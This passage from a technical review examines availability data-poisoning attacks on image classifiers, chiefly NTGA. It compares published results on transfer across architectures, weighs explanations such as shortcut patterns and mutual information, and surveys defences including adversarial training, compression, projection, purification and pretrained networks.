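
### Rankings that contradict each other

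Studies after Yuan and Wu's compared NTGA with more attacks but ranked them differently. Hapuarachchi and Xiong point out that one study ranked error-maximizing noise above NTGA and another ranked it below, so they trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned in eight ways. NTGA left the network with 55.32% accuracy, which makes it a weaker attack than DeepConfuse (40.21%) and error-minimizing noise (30.76%).

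Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Five attacks appear in both studies. One is robust error-minimizing noise. Fu and colleagues designed this variant to survive adversarial training, a defence in which the victim trains on deliberately altered images. Another is autoregressive noise, a pattern made by a fixed rule. The table gives the accuracies of the poisoned networks.

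| Attack | Hapuarachchi and Xiong's ResNet50 | Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 30.76% | 23.57% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 52.88% | 23.33% |
| NTGA | 55.32% | 19.01% |
| Autoregressive | 57.95% | 15.28% |
| Error-maximizing | 76.56% | 11.66% |

The two studies rank the attacks in exactly opposite orders. Error-maximizing noise is the weakest attack in one and the strongest in the other, on the same dataset and architecture.

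The training procedures probably explain much of this. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fine-tuned a pretrained network for 30 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no cropping or flipping. Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 passes with random crops and flips and an initial learning rate of 0.5. A pretrained network already has useful features, and a low learning rate changes them slowly, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured whether a poison can override existing features rather than whether it can stop a network from learning them. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also used NTGA noise computed with the convolutional surrogate, while Zhu and colleagues used the fully connected version.

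Both kinds of victim are realistic, and a data owner can't choose which one they will face. Newer attacks outperform NTGA in both studies, but which ones do so depends on the victim.

### Transfer across architectures

Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks on eight architectures, a much wider transfer test than Yuan and Wu's. Of the attacks in the table below, GUE and MI-UE have not come up before. GUE computes its noise by solving a game between attacker and victim, and MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own method. Among the architectures, the vision transformer divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to compare, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s. All figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

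| Victim | Clean | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | NTGA | Autoregressive | GUE | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 23.11% | 17.41% | 12.04% | 9.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.91% | 24.87% | 11.80% | 19.83% | 16.50% | 12.46% | 9.93% |
| Vision transformer | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% | 43.55% | 24.16% | 17.72% | 15.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 44.06% | 73.33% | 13.30% | 10.80% |
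| Fully connected, 3 layers | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 44.81% | 62.02% | 16.97% | 14.16% |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 39.34% | 56.75% | 22.08% | 17.82% |

Error-maximizing and autoregressive noise greatly reduced the accuracy of the large convolutional networks but had almost no effect on the fully connected ones. A researcher who tested only on ResNet and DenseNet would have concluded that both poisons transfer very well.

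NTGA harmed DenseNet-121 more than it harmed the three-layer fully connected network, even though the surrogate here was also fully connected. DenseNet-121 kept about an eighth of its above-chance accuracy ($s=0.12$), while the fully connected network kept two thirds ($s=0.67$). We would expect the opposite if resemblance to the surrogate decided how well a poison transfers. The vision transformer was also more accurate under NTGA than under any of the other eight attacks.

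A data owner who knows nothing about the victim might judge an attack by its worst result, meaning the highest accuracy any victim kept. NTGA does fairly well by this measure, at 44.81%, compared with 61.03% for error-maximizing noise and 73.33% for autoregressive noise. Error-minimizing noise does better, at 32.50%, although it was among the weakest attacks on the ResNets. MI-UE does best, at 17.82%, but its inventors ran the comparison, and independent tests would be more convincing.

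The dataset can also change which attack works better. GUE beat NTGA comfortably on CIFAR-10, but NTGA was stronger on CIFAR-100, where it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 3.08%, compared with 22.79% for GUE. Zhu and colleagues also used 130,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 8/255. NTGA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on these from about 80% to 8.42%, and error-minimizing noise lowered it to 1.26%. The NTGA result is much stronger evidence than Yuan and Wu's own two-class test that the attack works on larger photographs.

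### Testing Yuan and Wu's explanation

Yuan and Wu give three reasons why NTGA's poisons transfer. The kernel formula averages over infinitely many random networks, so the poison does not depend on the victim's weights. Wide networks can approximate any function, so the surrogate can "cover" victims of any architecture. Finally, a wider surrogate has a smoother loss, which helps gradient ascent find poisons that also work on other models.

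The NTGA experiments show that using an infinitely wide surrogate and averaging over random networks are not enough, since some attacks failed with the same width and averaging as the successful ones. With the fully connected surrogate and a training time of $t=\infty$, the poison left a ResNet18 with 89.90% accuracy, and the poison computed with a block size of 1 was just as harmless. NTGA therefore also needs a suitable training time and many interacting images.

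#### Averaging over random networks

Averaging over networks is a sensible way to handle unknown weights, and MetaPoison also depended on it. But every network in NTGA's average has the same architecture, so averaging doesn't address the unknown architecture. It also doesn't supply learned features, which made a large difference in Hayase and Oh's backdoor experiments.

Chen and colleagues (2023) get variety with less computation by computing poison on saved checkpoints of a model, chosen because they behave differently from one another. Hapuarachchi and Xiong, who describe this method, suggest that NTGA could similarly use an ensemble of surrogates.

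#### Approximating any function

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function, some wide enough network with suitable weights approximates it closely. Poisoning, however, depends on which function a network learns from a given training set, and the theorem doesn't determine that. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, but two polynomials fitted to the same points by different rules can disagree almost everywhere between those points.

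For a given kernel, training set and training time, NTGA also computes only one function, the mean prediction. It doesn't search over all the functions that wide networks can represent. A victim with different layers, loss or learning rate may learn a different function from the same pictures. In Hayase and Oh's tests, for example, the NTK and Laplace models were equally accurate on clean data but not equally easy to poison. The approximation argument therefore adds little to the explanation.

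#### Smoothness

The smoothness argument has some direct evidence. Yuan and Wu looked at the Hessian of the loss with respect to the training images, rather than the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the images change. If a poison sits at a peak with curvature $-\lambda$ in some direction, moving a distance $d$ in that direction lowers the loss by about $\lambda d^2/2$. So if the victim's peak is slightly displaced from the surrogate's, a poison loses much more of its effect on a sharp peak than on a broad one.

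They computed the 100 largest eigenvalues for fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer and for convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The eigenvalues became more evenly distributed as the networks became wider, which they take to imply a smoother loss. This is a local measurement, as they acknowledge, and an even spread is not quite the same as low curvature. More importantly, they did not compute poisons on each of these networks and compare how well the poisons transferred, so the link from smoothness to transfer remains a hypothesis.

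It is a reasonable hypothesis, since Engstrom and colleagues found exact gradients nearly useless until they had made the training procedure smoother. But width need not be the main source of smoothness in NTGA. In the kernel formula, each eigenvector of the training matrix contributes in proportion to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now an eigenvalue of the kernel. This factor can never exceed $\eta t$. For $\lambda=0.0001$ it is 99.5 when $\eta t=100$, but 10,000 when $t$ is infinite. A short training time therefore limits how strongly the predictions depend on the weakest patterns in the data, which probably makes the attacker's loss smoother as well. That would fit the failure at $t=\infty$, although early stopping explains the failure too.

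### Poisons as shortcuts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a different explanation in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*. The noise contains a simple pattern for each class, which any network learns more easily than the pictures' real content. The network then relies on the pattern, which clean test pictures don't have. On this view, a poison transfers because the pattern is easy for any network to learn, so the surrogate doesn't need to resemble the victim.

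A simple model shows how a faint pattern can do so much damage. Suppose there are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The real content of a training picture gives a measurement of $ay$ plus random variation with standard deviation 1. The added pattern gives a measurement of $by$ plus the natural variation of pictures along that pattern, with standard deviation $\tau$. The best linear classifier gives the two measurements weights of $a$ and $b/\tau^2$. In a clean test picture the pattern is missing, but the natural variation along it is still there, multiplied by a large weight. With $r=b/\tau$, the test accuracy is

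$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $a=2$ and no pattern, this is 97.7%. For $r=10$ it is 65%, and for $r=20$ it is 58%, not much better than guessing. On the poisoned training pictures, the classifier is almost always right.

Such values of $r$ are possible within a small budget. A pattern that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. This gives $r=10$ if clean pictures vary along the pattern with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is plausible for a pattern that natural pictures rarely contain.

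#### Patterns without a surrogate

If the shortcut explanation is right, an attacker should be able to invent a pattern without a surrogate. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, Yu and colleagues generated synthetic noise that separates the classes linearly, processed it to withstand image augmentation, and found that it outperformed most of the attacks they tested. One-Pixel Shortcut, by Wu and colleagues (2022), changes a single pixel for each class. It doesn't limit how much that pixel changes, so the altered pixel can be conspicuous.

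In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's ResNet50 test, synthetic noise reduced accuracy to 47.30% and One-Pixel Shortcut reduced it to 32.21%. Both did more damage than NTGA, which left accuracy at 55.32%. These results count against the idea that transfer requires a representative surrogate, since synthetic noise and One-Pixel Shortcut don't use one, but they don't prove that NTGA works the same way.

#### Evidence from linear classifiers

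Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested more directly whether a linear classifier can use the noise. They fitted logistic regression to the CIFAR-10 training images and measured its accuracy on those same images. It reached 48.04% on clean images and 99.79% on NTGA images. They used whole images instead of the noise alone because someone who downloads the data does not have the clean originals to subtract.

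Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with a linear network, on the pictures and on the noise alone. The table lists the results of both studies alongside the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-18 on clean test pictures.

| Attack | Logistic regression, training pictures | Linear network, training pictures | Linear network, noise alone | ResNet-18, clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04% | 47.99% | | 94.45% |
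| Error-minimizing | 99.98% | 99.37% | 99.32% | 24.17% |
| NTGA | 99.79% | 95.02% | 99.94% | 23.11% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 77.82% | 81.46% | 92.97% | 22.94% |
| Error-maximizing | 76.12% | 56.96% | 86.53% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 48.75% | 48.13% | 42.09% | 17.41% |

NTGA noise clearly contains a pattern that a linear classifier can use, and Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that real networks rely on it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Sandoval-Segura's team estimated the linearly separable part of the noise and removed it from the pictures, which raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on NTGA pictures from 40.78% to 82.21%.

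#### How a kernel can produce a shortcut

Yuan and Wu's formula for short training times shows why a kernel surrogate might arrive at such a pattern. Take two classes of equal size with labels $y_j=\pm1$, shift the pictures so that they average zero, and use the simplest kernel, the inner product $x\cdot x'$. The surrogate's score for a picture $x$ is then proportional to $x\cdot w$, with

$$w=\frac1N\sum_j y_j(x_j+\delta_j)=m+\frac1N\sum_j y_j\delta_j.$$

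Here $m$ is half the difference between the average pictures of the two classes. The attacker wants low scores for the correct class on clean pictures, which means making $m\cdot w$ as small as possible. The best choice within the budget is

$$\delta_j=-y_j\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(m),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=m-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(m).$$

In this simplified two-class calculation, every picture in a class gets the same noise and the two classes get opposite noise, so a linear classifier can separate the noise perfectly. The real attack uses a nonlinear kernel, ten classes and often a longer training time, so its noise varies from picture to picture, but the calculation may explain why pictures in the same class share so much of it.

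In the same calculation, suppose that $m$ is 0.02 at some pixel and the budget is 0.031. The weight there becomes $-0.011$, so a feature that indicates class $1$ now counts as evidence for class $-1$. If this happens at most pixels, the model will misclassify clean pictures more often than if it guessed, which a random pattern would not cause.

Real victims have scored below chance. On MNIST, NTGA with $t=1$ left the fully connected network with 3.95% accuracy, whereas a pattern unrelated to the test pictures should leave a network near 10%. NTGA's noise is therefore better described as a shortcut that also reverses some real features. The attacker needs some model of the data to find those features, and the surrogate may contribute more to finding them than it does to transfer.

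### Noise that no linear classifier can use

Autoregressive noise, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the main counterexample to the linear version of the shortcut explanation. It needs no surrogate. Logistic regression reached only 48.75% accuracy on the altered training images, almost the same as on clean ones, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had 17.41% accuracy on clean test images.

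Autoregressive noise computes each value from its neighbours, using a fixed rule for each class. A one-dimensional example shows why this defeats a linear classifier. In class A, every value equals the one before it, so the noise is $8,8,8,8$ or $-8,-8,-8,-8$. In class B, every value is the negative of the one before it, so the noise is $8,-8,8,-8$ or $-8,8,-8,8$. The starting sign is random for each picture. Flipping the sign of the noise flips the sign of any linear classifier's score for it. Both classes therefore have scores on both sides of zero, and no single threshold separates them.

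A convolutional network does not have this difficulty. A filter that subtracts each value from the next gives zero everywhere in class A and $\pm16$ in class B, and the ReLU units after it can detect the size of the difference regardless of its sign. Convolutional networks are built from small local filters like this one, so they can learn the pattern easily. A fully connected network would have to learn the same comparison separately at every position, which may be why autoregressive noise had no effect on the fully connected victims.

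Whether a pattern is easy therefore depends on the victim. In support of this, Zhu and colleagues found that the linear separability of the poisoned pictures hardly predicts how much each of nine attacks harms a ResNet-18. The rank correlation is 0.28, where 1 means the same order and $-1$ the opposite order. Their figures for the three-layer fully connected network give a correlation of 0.63, which rises to 0.98 when the TUE attack is left out. A linear network fits TUE's pictures perfectly, although they barely harm the fully connected victims.

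Error-maximizing noise can also harm a network when the noise has no strong linear pattern. To raise the loss of a trained ResNet-18, the noise has to add features that the model associates with other classes. If a picture of a cat gains features of a dog and keeps the label "cat", the victim learns that those features mean "cat". The poison works on victims that use similar features, which would explain why it transferred to DenseNet-121 but had almost no effect on fully connected networks.

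Zhu and colleagues raise another objection to the linear explanation. A linear classifier trained on poisoned pictures kept 32% to 37% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 39.13% after clean training. If the noise were a linear shortcut, a linear classifier should lose much of its accuracy, since it can only learn linear patterns. But they say they trained victims with random crops and flips, which they left out when they measured separability. Shifting a pattern by a few pixels makes it much harder for a linear classifier to use, so the drop may be small because of the cropping. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained their logistic regression without crops or flips, but they report only its training accuracy, not the accuracy on clean test pictures that would answer the objection.

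The projection experiment doesn't fully fit the shortcut explanation either. When Zhu and colleagues applied the method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, it restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to 78.14% on NTGA pictures, as the explanation predicts. But it also restored accuracy to 84.69% on autoregressive noise, which has no linear pattern to remove, and to only 29.61% on robust error-minimizing noise, which a linear network can largely separate. The method must therefore change more in the pictures than their linear shortcut.

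### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation that should cover both linear and non-linear patterns. Let $Z$ be the features that a trained network computes from a clean picture and $Z'$ the features it computes from the poisoned version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is high if knowing the clean features removes most of the uncertainty about the poisoned ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that effective poisons lower it, so what the network learns from poisoned pictures is of little use on clean ones.

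Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so the features were projected onto 2,000 pairs of random directions and the estimates for each pair were averaged. For a ResNet-18, the average was 0.7122 with clean data, 0.6747 with harmless random noise, 0.6126 with NTGA and 0.5622 with autoregressive noise. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. The reduction in mutual information and the damage both grew with the depth of the network. With error-minimizing noise, the reduction was 0.0372 for a linear classifier, 0.0722 for a ResNet-18 and 0.0886 for a ResNet-152.

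They report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy, compared with 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise. The comparison is uneven because only the 0.78 includes random noise, which has almost no effect on accuracy. Without random noise, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70. Without MI-UE, which they designed to lower mutual information, it is 0.57. That is still higher than the correlation for linear separability, but with only eight attacks it could be due to chance.

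Similar drops in mutual information evidently don't always come with similar damage. Under normal training, error-minimizing noise lowered the mutual information by 0.0722 and the accuracy of the ResNet-18 by 70.28 points. Under adversarial training, it lowered the mutual information by 0.0731 but the accuracy by only 0.53 points. Random noise also lowered mutual information more under adversarial training, by 0.0524 instead of 0.0375, so the drop in excess of random noise shrank from 0.0347 to 0.0207. But this excess fell by less than half, while the damage almost disappeared.

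Under assumptions that include normally distributed features, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the network's error on clean pictures. The limit rises as the mutual information falls, so lower mutual information allows more errors but doesn't guarantee them.

Low mutual information may also result from a shortcut. MI-UE lowers it by making the features of all poisoned pictures in a class as similar as possible. A network that recognizes a class by its noise would also compute nearly the same features for every picture in the class, and those features would depend little on the clean content. If so, the mutual-information account extends the shortcut explanation to patterns that a linear classifier can't use. The experiments do not show that the loss of information causes the damage.

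### Making the data harder instead of easier

A shortcut makes the poisoned data easier to classify. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try the opposite, also without a surrogate network. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data, so it doesn't depend on an architecture. To estimate it, they predict the class probabilities of each picture from the labels of the other pictures, weighted by similarity:

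$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}[y_j=c]\,k(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{j\ne i}k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The kernel $k$ is a general-purpose one, such as a Gaussian, and $[y_j=c]$ is 1 if picture $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated Bayes error is 1 minus the largest estimated class probability for each picture, averaged over the pictures. The attacker uses projected gradient ascent to alter the pictures and raise this error.

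Zhang and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 training set in which half the images were clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with noise from an existing method raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with their own noise lowered accuracy to 69.68%. Their altered images did harm even when the network had plenty of clean ones, whereas shortcuts usually do not.

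They describe the method as provable and independent of the training algorithm. They prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the altered data will not fall, but the proof does not bound a victim's accuracy on clean test images. If the result holds up on many architectures, though, it would be an example of transfer that needs neither a representative surrogate nor an easy pattern.

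Most designers still use one trained surrogate. In *DiffUE*, Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph as 512 numbers that describe its overall content and style, alter those numbers and generate a new photograph from them. They choose alterations that bring a ResNet18's loss close to zero. The change can look like a shift in lighting instead of a fixed pattern of pixels, but the method still depends on the same changes being as easy for other networks to learn as they are for the ResNet18.

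### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One test that needs little compute would be to shuffle finished NTGA noise among pictures with the same label. This keeps any pattern that a class shares but breaks the match between each picture and the noise that the kernel calculation produced for it. If victim models trained on the shuffled data do just as badly, the shared pattern causes the damage, but if they recover, the picture-by-picture calculation matters.

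Zhu and colleagues added NTGA noise only to the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10's training set. The network's accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 4.0%, while its accuracy on the other nine classes was 95.1%. NTGA's objective normally assumes that all the training pictures change together, but adding noise to one class was enough to make the network misclassify almost all clean pictures of that class.

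Another test would add the training noise for one class to clean test pictures of another. A victim that relies on a shortcut should predict the noise's class, for example by classifying a frog with aeroplane noise as an aeroplane. Repeating this with different architectures would show whether they all learned the same pattern. A test of the surrogate would compare the victims' mistakes on clean pictures with those the kernel formula predicts. This is stricter than comparing accuracies, because two models can both score 35% and get different pictures wrong.

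Testing the smoothness argument would require computing the same attack on surrogates of increasing width, with training time, block size and budget held fixed, and training the same victims on each poison. Comparing one very wide network with an average over many narrow ones would separate the effect of smoothness from that of averaging. The test would also need to measure how easily a linear classifier and a small convolutional network can separate each version of the noise. If wider surrogates transfer better even when their noise is no easier to separate, that would support Yuan and Wu's explanation. If the damage depends on separability regardless of width, an infinitely wide surrogate is just one way of finding an effective pattern.

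## What happens when the victim trains differently

The transfer tests so far mostly changed the victim's architecture and kept the rest of the training fairly standard. Every training image carried the poison, and the network usually started from random weights. A stranger who copies the data may instead mix it with clean images, filter it, or start from a pretrained network.

### Clean data in the mixture

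Yuan and Wu simulated a scraper who collects pictures from several owners, only one of whom uses NTGA. They varied the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 from 0% to 100% and trained a fully connected network and a DenseNet121 on each mixture. NTGA did more damage than RFA and DeepConfuse throughout. But accuracy did not fall significantly when only part of the data was poisoned, because the networks could learn from the clean pictures.

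Extending the two-class shortcut model to mixtures shows how few clean pictures this can take. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training pictures carries the pattern and that the victim fits a linear classifier by least squares. The pattern is now an unreliable guide to the label, so the classifier gives it less weight. The accuracy on clean test pictures becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+w^2}}\right),\qquad w=\frac{qr}{1+q(1-q)r^2},$$

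where $a$ is the strength of the real content and $r$ is the strength of the pattern, each relative to its natural variation. For $a=2$ and $r=20$, accuracy is 58% when every picture carries the pattern. It rises to 81% when 1% of the pictures are clean and to 96% when 5% are clean, compared with 97.7% for a fully clean set. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Someone who owns a small share of a scraped dataset therefore can't expect to ruin the model. Yuan and Wu suggest that the result may still be "good enough for the attacker", since it encourages the scraper to discard the altered pictures. To do so, the scraper has to identify them, which is possible for NTGA with a detection algorithm that Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe, based on the linear separability of the noise.

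An owner can do much better by altering every picture of one class, as the test with NTGA noise on the aeroplanes alone showed. The practical use is in face recognition, where each person is a class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which introduced error-maximizing noise, repeats the face-recognition test of Huang, Ma and colleagues with the same budget of 8/255 and noise on the protected people's pictures only. It uses a version of error-maximizing noise that pushes each picture towards a chosen wrong class. The model recognized the protected people 8% of the time, half the rate under error-minimizing noise.

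However, few people control every picture of their own face. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (ICLR Blogposts) notes that people forget to alter some pictures and that friends upload others. A trainer who has both altered and unaltered pictures of the same person can teach a network to treat them alike.

### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, the network only has to classify each picture as it is. In adversarial training, it has to classify the picture correctly after the worst change within a radius $\rho$:

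$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\rho}\;L\big(f(X+\delta+\delta';\theta),\,Y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the owner's poison, and $\delta'$ is a further change that the trainer recomputes for every picture as training proceeds. If $\rho$ is at least as large as the owner's budget $\epsilon$, one of the allowed changes is $\delta'=-\delta$, which restores the clean picture. The loss on the clean picture can therefore never exceed the worst loss within the radius:

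$$L\big(f(X;\theta),Y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\rho}L\big(f(X+\delta+\delta';\theta),Y\big).$$

A trainer who makes the right-hand side small also fits the clean pictures without ever seeing them. The trainer needs to know only roughly how large the poison is, not how the owner computed it.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Tao and colleagues used adversarial training on NTGA-poisoned images and got almost the same test accuracy as with clean ones. Fu and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training defeats NTGA, error-minimizing noise and error-maximizing noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong then ran their own test on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, a convolutional network, using a radius of 4/255. Clean data typically gives about 85% accuracy in this setting.

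| Attack | VGG19 accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Synthetic noise | 85.84% |
| Error-maximizing | 85.11% |
| DeepConfuse | 84.91% |
| NTGA | 83.41% |
| Autoregressive | 79.94% |
| Error-minimizing | 72.41% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 51.09% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 12.20% |

NTGA lowered the victim's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The inequality can't fully explain such a small drop, since a radius of 4/255 is only half of the usual budget. If one class had noise of $+8$ steps at every pixel and the other had $-8$, a change of 4 steps would leave $+4$ and $-4$, and the network could still tell them apart. NTGA's noise varies from picture to picture, so it probably separates the classes by a margin small enough for a change of 4 steps to close.

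One-Pixel Shortcut still works against adversarial training because it doesn't limit how far the chosen pixel may change, and a training radius of 4 steps can't hide a change of 100. Robust error-minimizing noise limits the size of its changes and uses an adversarially trained surrogate. Stable error-minimizing noise, a later variant, trains the noise against random changes instead of worst-case ones.

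Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest giving NTGA an adversarially trained surrogate as well. This would be difficult because NTGA's closed-form prediction assumes that the training images stay fixed, whereas adversarial training changes them at every step based on the network's current weights.

The defence also makes training slower, because finding the worst change takes several gradient computations per picture. With ten, a training step takes about eleven times as much computation. The defence also makes the network less accurate. With it, VGG19 reaches 85% on clean data, well below the 90% or more that large convolutional networks reach under ordinary training. The network does gain some resistance to adversarial examples, and Tao and colleagues found that NTGA barely reduces this resistance. Adversarially trained networks kept around 50% accuracy under attack at test time when trained on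 clean data, and slightly less when trained on data with NTGA noise.

### Changing the pictures before training

Defences that need less computation alter the pictures and then train normally. Random flips and crops are not enough, since Yuan and Wu trained a ResNet18 with both and it still lost most of its accuracy. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that converting the pictures to grayscale or compressing them as JPEGs works against many kinds of noise, including NTGA's.

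Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with a weighted average, commonly 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Suppose that the noise adds 8 steps to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green. The grey value changes by

$$8\times(0.299-0.587+0.114)\approx-1.4,$$

so most of the pattern is gone. Noise that moves all three colours together would survive. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, more coarsely for the fine ones. If the rounding step for a fine wave is 20, noise that raises its strength from 0 to 6 disappears, because 6 rounds back to 0.

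In an earlier study, Hapuarachchi and colleagues enlarged the training set with copies blurred, recoloured, or processed to shrink or spread bright areas. NTGA and the other clean-label availability attacks they tested no longer protected the data.

#### Projection

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues remove the noise more selectively, by exploiting its linear separability. They fit a linear classifier to the altered pictures, which gives one weight vector for each of the ten classes. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those ten directions, the trainer replaces each picture $x$ with

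$$x-QQ^\top x$$

and trains on the result. This removes ten dimensions out of 3,072, so most of the picture's content remains. On NTGA data the ten directions mostly follow the noise, which is why projection could restore a ResNet18's accuracy to 82.21%. The trainer needs no clean pictures and no knowledge of NTGA, but the method does little against robust error-minimizing noise.

#### Purification

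AVATAR, a method by Dolatabadi and colleagues, cleans each altered picture by adding Gaussian noise and then removing it with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing random noise step by step.

The added noise can't hide the owner's pattern by itself. A pattern of 8/255 across all values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value also has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the pattern's direction, so the pattern's length is still about 17 times that standard deviation. The diffusion model has to remove the pattern by rebuilding the picture to resemble its own training data, which did not contain it.

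AVATAR worked against NTGA, error-minimizing noise and error-maximizing noise. It also did better than the common augmentations Cutout (blanking out part of a picture), mixup (blending two pictures) and CutMix (pasting part of one picture into another). Yu and colleagues claim even better results against NTGA with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. Both methods require a model of what natural pictures look like, which must be trained on other pictures.

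#### Noise designed to survive

An owner who expects a particular transformation $T$ can compute the surrogate's loss on $T(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$, possibly averaged over many random choices of $T$. The resulting noise uses only patterns that $T$ preserves. Gong and colleagues do something similar in ARMOR, which combines a specially designed surrogate with a strategy for choosing augmentations. Liu and colleagues adapted error-minimizing and synthetic noise to withstand transformations such as grayscale.

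Hapuarachchi and Xiong note that Liu and colleagues left NTGA out. In principle, an owner could compute the kernel between grayscale images, since grayscale conversion is a weighted sum and gradients can pass through it. The owner would still have to guess the victim's transformation in advance, and accounting for each additional transformation leaves fewer patterns to use.

### Learning without labels and for other tasks

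Availability attacks link a pattern to a label, so they depend on the victim learning from labels. In contrastive learning, the network first learns features without labels. SimCLR, a well-known version, makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different pictures different features. The trainer then fits a classifier to the features.

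A pattern that all frog images share is much less useful for this task. It separates frogs from ships but can't distinguish one frog from another, so the network has to use the real content as well. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that NTGA was ineffective against SimCLR. He, Zha and Katabi found that error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise also fail against contrastive learning. They then designed poisons for contrastive learning, but a data owner would have to know to use them.

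A trainer may also want the images for something other than classification. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, tested three recent methods on a range of computer-vision tasks. None of them reduced performance significantly and consistently across the tasks. Qu and colleagues propose a noise generator that is trained on some tasks and tested on others during training, so that the noise might also work on tasks the owner did not foresee.

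### Pretrained networks

Many people train image classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which needs less computation and fewer labelled images than training from scratch. Starting from a pretrained network also weakens most of the poisons, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire*. They fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and compared the results with training from random weights.

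| Attack | Random initial weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.10% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

TUE reduced the randomly initialized network's accuracy to chance but lowered the pretrained network's by less than two points. GUE still left a pretrained ResNet-50 with 71.42% accuracy, though it seems to be an exception. A shortcut loses its advantage when the network can already recognize the real content. The poisons gradually regained their effect as Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones.

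BAIT is their own attack. Owners can't fix the older methods just by giving them a pretrained surrogate: error-minimizing noise still left 59.84% accuracy that way. BAIT therefore changes the objective as well. It computes one noise pattern per class in two alternating steps:

1. Train the pretrained surrogate to classify frogs with frog noise as frogs, as a victim would.
2. Put ship noise on the frogs, and adjust that noise until the surrogate classifies them as ships.

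The second step makes the noise outweigh content that the surrogate already recognizes. Li and colleagues start with the surrogate's highest-ranked wrong class, then use random classes and finally the lowest-ranked class. The victim's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage, compared with 14.40% with all three.

In the main experiments, the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture and pretraining, which favours the attack. But BAIT also worked when they differed. Noise computed with ImageNet weights reduced accuracy to 20.58% on a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and to 9.75% on one pretrained on house numbers. Vision transformers resisted all the attacks better, but BAIT still damaged them most. BAIT also survived JPEG compression down to low quality. At a quality setting of 90, which barely changes a picture, accuracy under GUE rose from 23.17% to 60.94%, while under BAIT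 it was 15.91%. Accuracy under BAIT reached 68.08% only at a setting of 10, which also lowered accuracy on clean data to 73.95%. Projection would be a harder test, since every picture in a class carries the same noise.

#### Which layers the trainer freezes

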